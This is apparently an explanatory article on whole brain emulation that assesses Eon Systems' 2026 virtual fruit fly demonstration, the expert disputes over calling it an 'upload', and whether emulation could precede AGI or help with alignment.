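Even if the person being copied is trustworthy, small errors in how the copy's synapses change could keep it from staying like them. Djbinder points out that antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and that a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out as the right person and then drift, as someone might after years on a drug.

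Speed alone should not alter anyone's values, because a program that runs faster goes through the same steps. But at five times normal speed, drift that normally takes a year to develop would show up in about ten weeks. The upload would also live through five years for every year its friends and family lived, which could change a person even if the emulation were perfect.

Five times normal speed is also roughly the limit that djbinder calculates for a detailed emulation on about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The program has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and all the processors must finish one update before starting the next. At normal speed, they have 100 microseconds for each update. The calculation takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication between processors at five times normal speed but none at ten times. More processors would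 help, at greater cost, but at 100 times normal speed a single message across the network would take the whole microsecond available.

Djbinder worked out these rough numbers with the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices behind them. They assume present-day hardware, and a better interconnect, like the kind Fathom worked on, would raise the upper limit. Even so, the comparison with transistors is misleading, because an emulation has to wait for thousands of chips to exchange data. Djbinder also estimates that the same 20,000 processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

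An upload would therefore have to become more intelligent as well as faster to keep up with a superintelligence, and that would require editing it. If a mild drug can change someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could change it much more. The effects would also be harder to interpret, djbinder expects, than changes to an AI system whose designers chose its structure.

Software has one advantage over a living brain here, because engineers could edit a copy, compare it with the original and go back if something went wrong. But values become apparent over months or years, so each test would be long, and every failed copy might be a person. According to Foresight Institute, the philosopher Robert Long argued at the 2023 workshop that emulations are an easy case for moral concern because they have so much in common with us. Andregg also writes that anyone who builds this technology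 has to care about the beings it creates. Caring about them would rule out the quickest ways of testing an edit.

So the premise is plausible for an accurate, unaltered copy, at least over short periods. It is much less plausible for the faster and more intelligent upload that Andregg's argument depends on.

### Could emulation come first?

At the same workshop, David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, gave a talk called *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*, which described a pipeline similar in outline to Eon's. Dalrymple rejected electron microscopy with the usual stains and proposed swelling the tissue, labelling its receptors with fluorescent antibodies and imaging many slices in parallel. Experiments on human brain slices and organoids (small lab-grown clumps of brain tissue) would show how anatomy relates to activity, and AI would fill in whatever the scan missed.

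*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a later discussion that uses Dalrymple's online name, calls the proposal "huge if true". Dalrymple's talk offered a route but did not show that anyone could complete it in ten years, and even Dalrymple saw difficulties with tracing the neurons' long fibres. A speaker from Nectome, Song's company, was more optimistic, predicting a human upload within five years and a scan of every synapse for less than $100 million. Three of those five years have passed. At the same workshop, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart said she had cut her estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five, which would be 2028.

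Most forecasts for emulation are much later. Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Sandberg, now an Eon advisor, has given a median date of 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. Wissner-Gross told TBPN in March 2026 that people would be moving their minds to the cloud in five to ten years, but even that would be too late by Thiergart's estimate.

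These forecasts partly reflect how little money the field has. Fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation, and djbinder puts its dedicated funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Spending on the scale of AI would bring the dates forward. Advanced AI could also do much of the work, but some steps are physical. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and engineers would want to test the whole process on a mouse before they destroyed a human brain to scan it. Djbinder therefore expects emulation to arrive at least six months after AGI, and more probably over a year after. Changing that order would take a worldwide pause in AI development, and djbinder gives only a 1 per cent chance that one happens and that emulations prove useful during it.

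How much this weakens Andregg's case depends on which of his two questions uploading is meant to address. Uploads can determine what form superintelligence takes only if they come first, which now looks very unlikely. They could come later and still let people take part, which fits his line that emulation "allows humans to flourish in a world with superintelligence". But then somebody else must already have made the superintelligence safe, so uploading would no longer be a solution to alignment.

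Another objection concerns Andregg's second reason for emulating brains, the search for evolution's algorithms. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project which solves from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem will help people build more capable AI without producing an upload, and that this is the most likely result of any real progress. A reply on LessWrong mostly agrees but argues that mapping connections is worth doing for AI safety. Eon maps connections, but it also wants to learn how neurons compute, which is closer to what the essay warns about. The danger is probably small for now. Djbinder estimates that even $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

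### Where Eon stood in 2026

Andregg was still Eon's chief executive in March 2026, according to an account of the fly demonstration published that month by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation. At the time, Eon was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation or upload is, and was inviting outside researchers to help.

In the middle of the year, Eon was still hiring in San Francisco for jobs such as *Microscopy Scientist Tissue Processing & Expansion Microscopy*. The *Lab Technician* job included developing ways to stain pieces of brain more than a millimetre thick, so Eon was still working on the first step of its pipeline. On 6 December 2026, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* still presented the March demonstration as Eon's main achievement. There is no public record of a finished mouse scan or emulation, and the first of the two-year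 deadlines passed in November 2026.

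## The 2026 fruit fly demonstration and the dispute over "uploading"

Eon became widely known through a short video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts to eat, while a cloud of dots shaped like a fly's brain flickers beside it. Alexander Wissner-Gross posted the video on X in early March 2026. Barrientos's *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body* gives the date as 7 March. Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

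On 8 March Andregg went further, writing "We've uploaded a fruit fly" above a different cut of the video and calling the result "a real uploaded animal". The posts drew millions of views and a "wow" from Elon Musk. On 10 March Eon Systems published a much more cautious technical account, which described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". It credits the work to Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares and Philip Shiu. Andregg is not listed, so his part was apparently to run the company and announce the result.

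### How the virtual fly works

The fly's brain is a model that Shiu developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain, and gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Input from other neurons pushes its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards rest, and if it reaches −45 the neuron fires and resets. Two equations describe this:

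dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it is receiving. When a neuron upstream fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the upstream neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. By these equations, one signal through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs about 160 excitatory synapses to act at once, or fewer in quick succession. The 0.275 is the only number that Shiu and colleagues tuned. (Eon gives the size of the brain as about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The published model had 127,400 neurons.)

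The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan of a real one. It moves in MuJoCo, a program that simulates physical forces. Eon joined brain and body in a loop, which works like this when the fly grooms its antennae:

1. Virtual dust builds up on the fly. Eon's software turns the dust into activity in the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae.
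2. The brain model calculates its response. The touch neurons excite a few neurons deeper in the brain, which in turn excite descending neurons, the ones that carry commands to the body.
3. The software reads the firing of a descending neuron called aDN1 as a command to groom.
4. A controller in the body model brushes the forelegs over the antennae.
5. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

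The other behaviours work the same way. One type of descending neuron sets the forward speed, two types steer, and a motor neuron called MN9 triggers feeding.

In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, coordinate the six legs. FlyWire does not include these neurons, so the brain model does not generate the leg movements. Andregg said in his thread that nobody had scanned the body, so his team could not trace the motor neurons. Eon used a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and left the rest to controllers that had already learned to imitate fly movement. Its account compares this to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but the controllers that produce the leg movements did not come from the fly's brain.

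### What Eon added

Most of the parts already existed. Shiu's model, which had no body, had reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming. NeuroMechFly could already walk and groom, and it came with simulated smell and a separate model of the fly's visual system. The neuroscientist Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026) points out in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of rather similar behaviour produced without a connectome.

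Eon's own contribution was connecting the brain to the body in a closed loop. Futurism reports that Wissner-Gross contrasted this with an earlier virtual fly from DeepMind researchers, which used reinforcement learning instead of a connectome. The claim to a first also depends on the size of the brain, since the earlier OpenWorm project worked with a nervous system of just 302 neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Zeleznikow-Johnston calls the work "genuinely useful engineering" and thinks no fly researcher would have objected if Eon had announced it as the first closed loop between connectome-based models of brain and body.

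Eon Systems acknowledged several limits in its technical account. The simulated fly cannot learn, and it has no hunger, arousal or hormones to change how it responds. The team chose by hand how strongly a stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how sharply the fly turns at a given firing rate. The visual model feeds activity into the brain model, but this is "decorative" for now because it barely affects what the fly does. Objects looming towards the fly trigger escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not connected those neurons to the body. The 15-millisecond step may also be too long for some behaviours, as a real fruit fly beats its wings about three times in that interval.

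### Where the 91 per cent comes from

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy" but did not say what this measured. Eon's technical account does not explain it either. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, complained about this omission in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article in The Verge. Bates co-wrote the paper that the number almost certainly comes from.

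That paper, by Shiu and colleagues, came out 17 months before the video and involves no virtual body. They compared 164 predictions of the brain model with experiments on living flies, and 91 per cent matched. The figure therefore measures how well the brain model predicts the results of experiments, mostly on feeding, and not how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

Of the 164 predictions, 106 came from a single screen. The researchers activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and checked whether MN9 fired. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The researchers then used light to activate the same neurons in real flies and watched whether the proboscis moved.

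| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because 92 of the types did nothing in real flies. More informatively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that worked, with one false alarm, which is impressive for a model with a single tuned number. On the other 58 predictions, it was right 84 per cent of the time.

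The screen may also explain a second figure, 95 per cent. In his post, as reprinted by Human Progress, Wissner-Gross wrote that the earlier model predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy". Gizmodo then reported the figure as a measure of how well the virtual neurons' firing matched that of a real brain. Shiu and colleagues had warned against that reading, because the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

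Andregg drew the broader conclusion from the 91 per cent figure that a brain's wiring captures much of what it does. The evidence for this is good for these two circuits. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled those strengths.

In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this.

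But both circuits were already well understood, with known inputs and outputs, and even for these the model needed more than the wiring. It also needed data on which neurons are inhibitory, which Shiu and colleagues inferred from each neuron's predicted chemical transmitter. When they treated one transmitter, glutamate, as excitatory rather than inhibitory, false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent. They expect the model to do badly wherever circuits rely on constant inhibition or on slower chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

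### Could any brain have driven this body?

The most damaging criticism is that the video is weak evidence for the brain model, even if the model is good. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls the problem a "puppet effect". Carboncopies, which Andregg's former Halcyon colleague Randal Koene co-founded, wants brain emulation to succeed. It objects that a body that can already walk and groom can turn almost any signal into something that looks like behaviour. The setting makes this worse, because there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk forward.

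Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used deep reinforcement learning to train the combination to walk. It learned to walk like a fly, so a fly-like walk is not evidence of a fly-like brain. Eon had approached Brunton about a collaboration in early 2025 and presented a poster on its virtual fly at a neuroscience conference that year.

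Brunton's team trained an extra artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, whereas Eon says it set its links by hand, so the experiment does not prove that a worm's brain would work equally well in Eon's system. A direct test would be to shuffle the fly's connections and rerun the demonstration. Srinivas Turaga, who works on fly connectomes at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell whether its model did better.

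Judging by the earlier shuffling test, a shuffled brain would probably fail to start feeding, because MN9 would hardly ever fire. So the connectome probably helps determine when the virtual fly eats, but the test provides no evidence that it produces the leg movements that made the video so striking.

Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, because the model lacks transmitters and the strengths of connections. That is a little too harsh, since the model uses predicted transmitters and treats the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. But these are estimates, and a connectome leaves out a good deal more, including the current that each synapse passes, its delay and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat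 Saber?*).

The angriest response came from Kenneth Hayworth, who maps brains at Janelia. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Kenneth Hayworth* lists him as the foundation's president and co-founder. He has long advocated preserving brains so that people can upload them later. In a statement on X, he accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from fly researchers so that it could raise money from naive investors. He would accept the word "upload" when all 100,000 or more neurons behave as they do in a living fly doing the same thing, which he thinks is years or decades away.

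Aurelia Song, who had helped found Eon and by then described the role as advisory, replied that Hayworth was judging a one-line post as if it were a scientific paper. Song called the fly a "partial upload" and made a better case for it than Andregg had, arguing that a simple simulation of a connectome might have produced nothing like animal behaviour. Because it produced some, Song saw weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. The argument is reasonable, but the 2024 paper already contained the evidence for it.

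Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, also conceded to The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### What Andregg means by an upload

When The Verge put the experts' criticisms to him, Andregg conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" but said Eon had never claimed it was. He called it a "minimum viable product", the start-up term for the simplest working version of a product. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he said. He argued that there are different levels of upload, that nobody yet knows how much biology one has to capture, and that people would want a much higher level for themselves.

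Bates told The Verge that the phrase "real uploaded animal" was not credible, though he understood that hype can help with fundraising. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, thought it an open question whether uploading an animal is possible. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, of the London School of Economics, would drop the phrase "uploaded animal" because whole brain emulation leaves out the rest of the animal. Andregg had partly addressed this objection in his thread, where he said that Eon plans to scan both brain and body in future.

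It is also unclear which animal Eon uploaded, because the brain's wiring, the body and the walking style came from different flies, and the visual model does not represent any particular fly.

Zeleznikow-Johnston objects that the idea of levels is too broad. If a model that uses some real wiring counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's model was one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body, and so are many other models in neuroscience.

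A copy can be more or less faithful, as Andregg says, but "We've uploaded a fruit fly" does not specify a level, and levels mean little without a test for each. Carboncopies suggests some tests, such as whether the digital fly's internal compass works like a real one, whether it carries the memories of an individual fly, and whether its neural activity matches that of a living fly doing nothing in particular. The published brain model fails the last test by design, because its neurons stay silent until stimulated. Even a strong sugar signal activated only 455 of its 127,400 neurons.

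Andregg sets an even higher standard for human uploads, which he wants to keep a person's memories and values. Eon's simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, and the company has not reported testing whether it kept anything the original fly had learned.

### The claim that the fly is conscious

In his thread on 8 March, Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon took seriously the possibility that it has experiences and was working to give it a rich environment, "not just a test box". Within days he made a more definite claim, telling The Verge that Eon and its academic collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. The article does not name any collaborator who agrees.

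The reason he gave is weak. Eon itself says that vision hardly influenced the fly's behaviour, and the short script that Zeleznikow-Johnston describes would respond to sugar too. Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Nobody can justify that much certainty while it is still unsettled whether living flies are conscious, but nothing in the demonstration makes Andregg's view more likely. His earlier position, that nobody knows, was easier to defend. The richer environment is a precaution that takes little effort, though a fly that cannot learn or remember would probably benefit little from it.

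### What has followed

Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026), one of the more favourable early reactions, noted that Eon had not published the work. Bakhtiari wanted a technical report with the code and simulation environment so that other scientists could reproduce the work. The Transmitter found in the spring that Eon still had not released the specifics. There is no public record since then of a paper on the embodied fly, released code or an independent replication.

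Other researchers have since supplied the piece that Andregg said was missing. On 3 September 2026, Google and Janelia published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Within days, programmers were posting videos of virtual flies playing Doom and Super Mario 64, and videos of flies trading bitcoin and cutting doner kebab soon followed, according to *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026).

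Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its developer said it had learned a single track and could not play others. In some of the rest, a flexible trained program produced so much of the behavior that the connectome was "beside the point". Mineault thinks including the nerve cord could change this, because a simulated brain could then connect to the body through the fly's own wiring. In September, however, he still described a full loop through an intact connectome as an open research problem.
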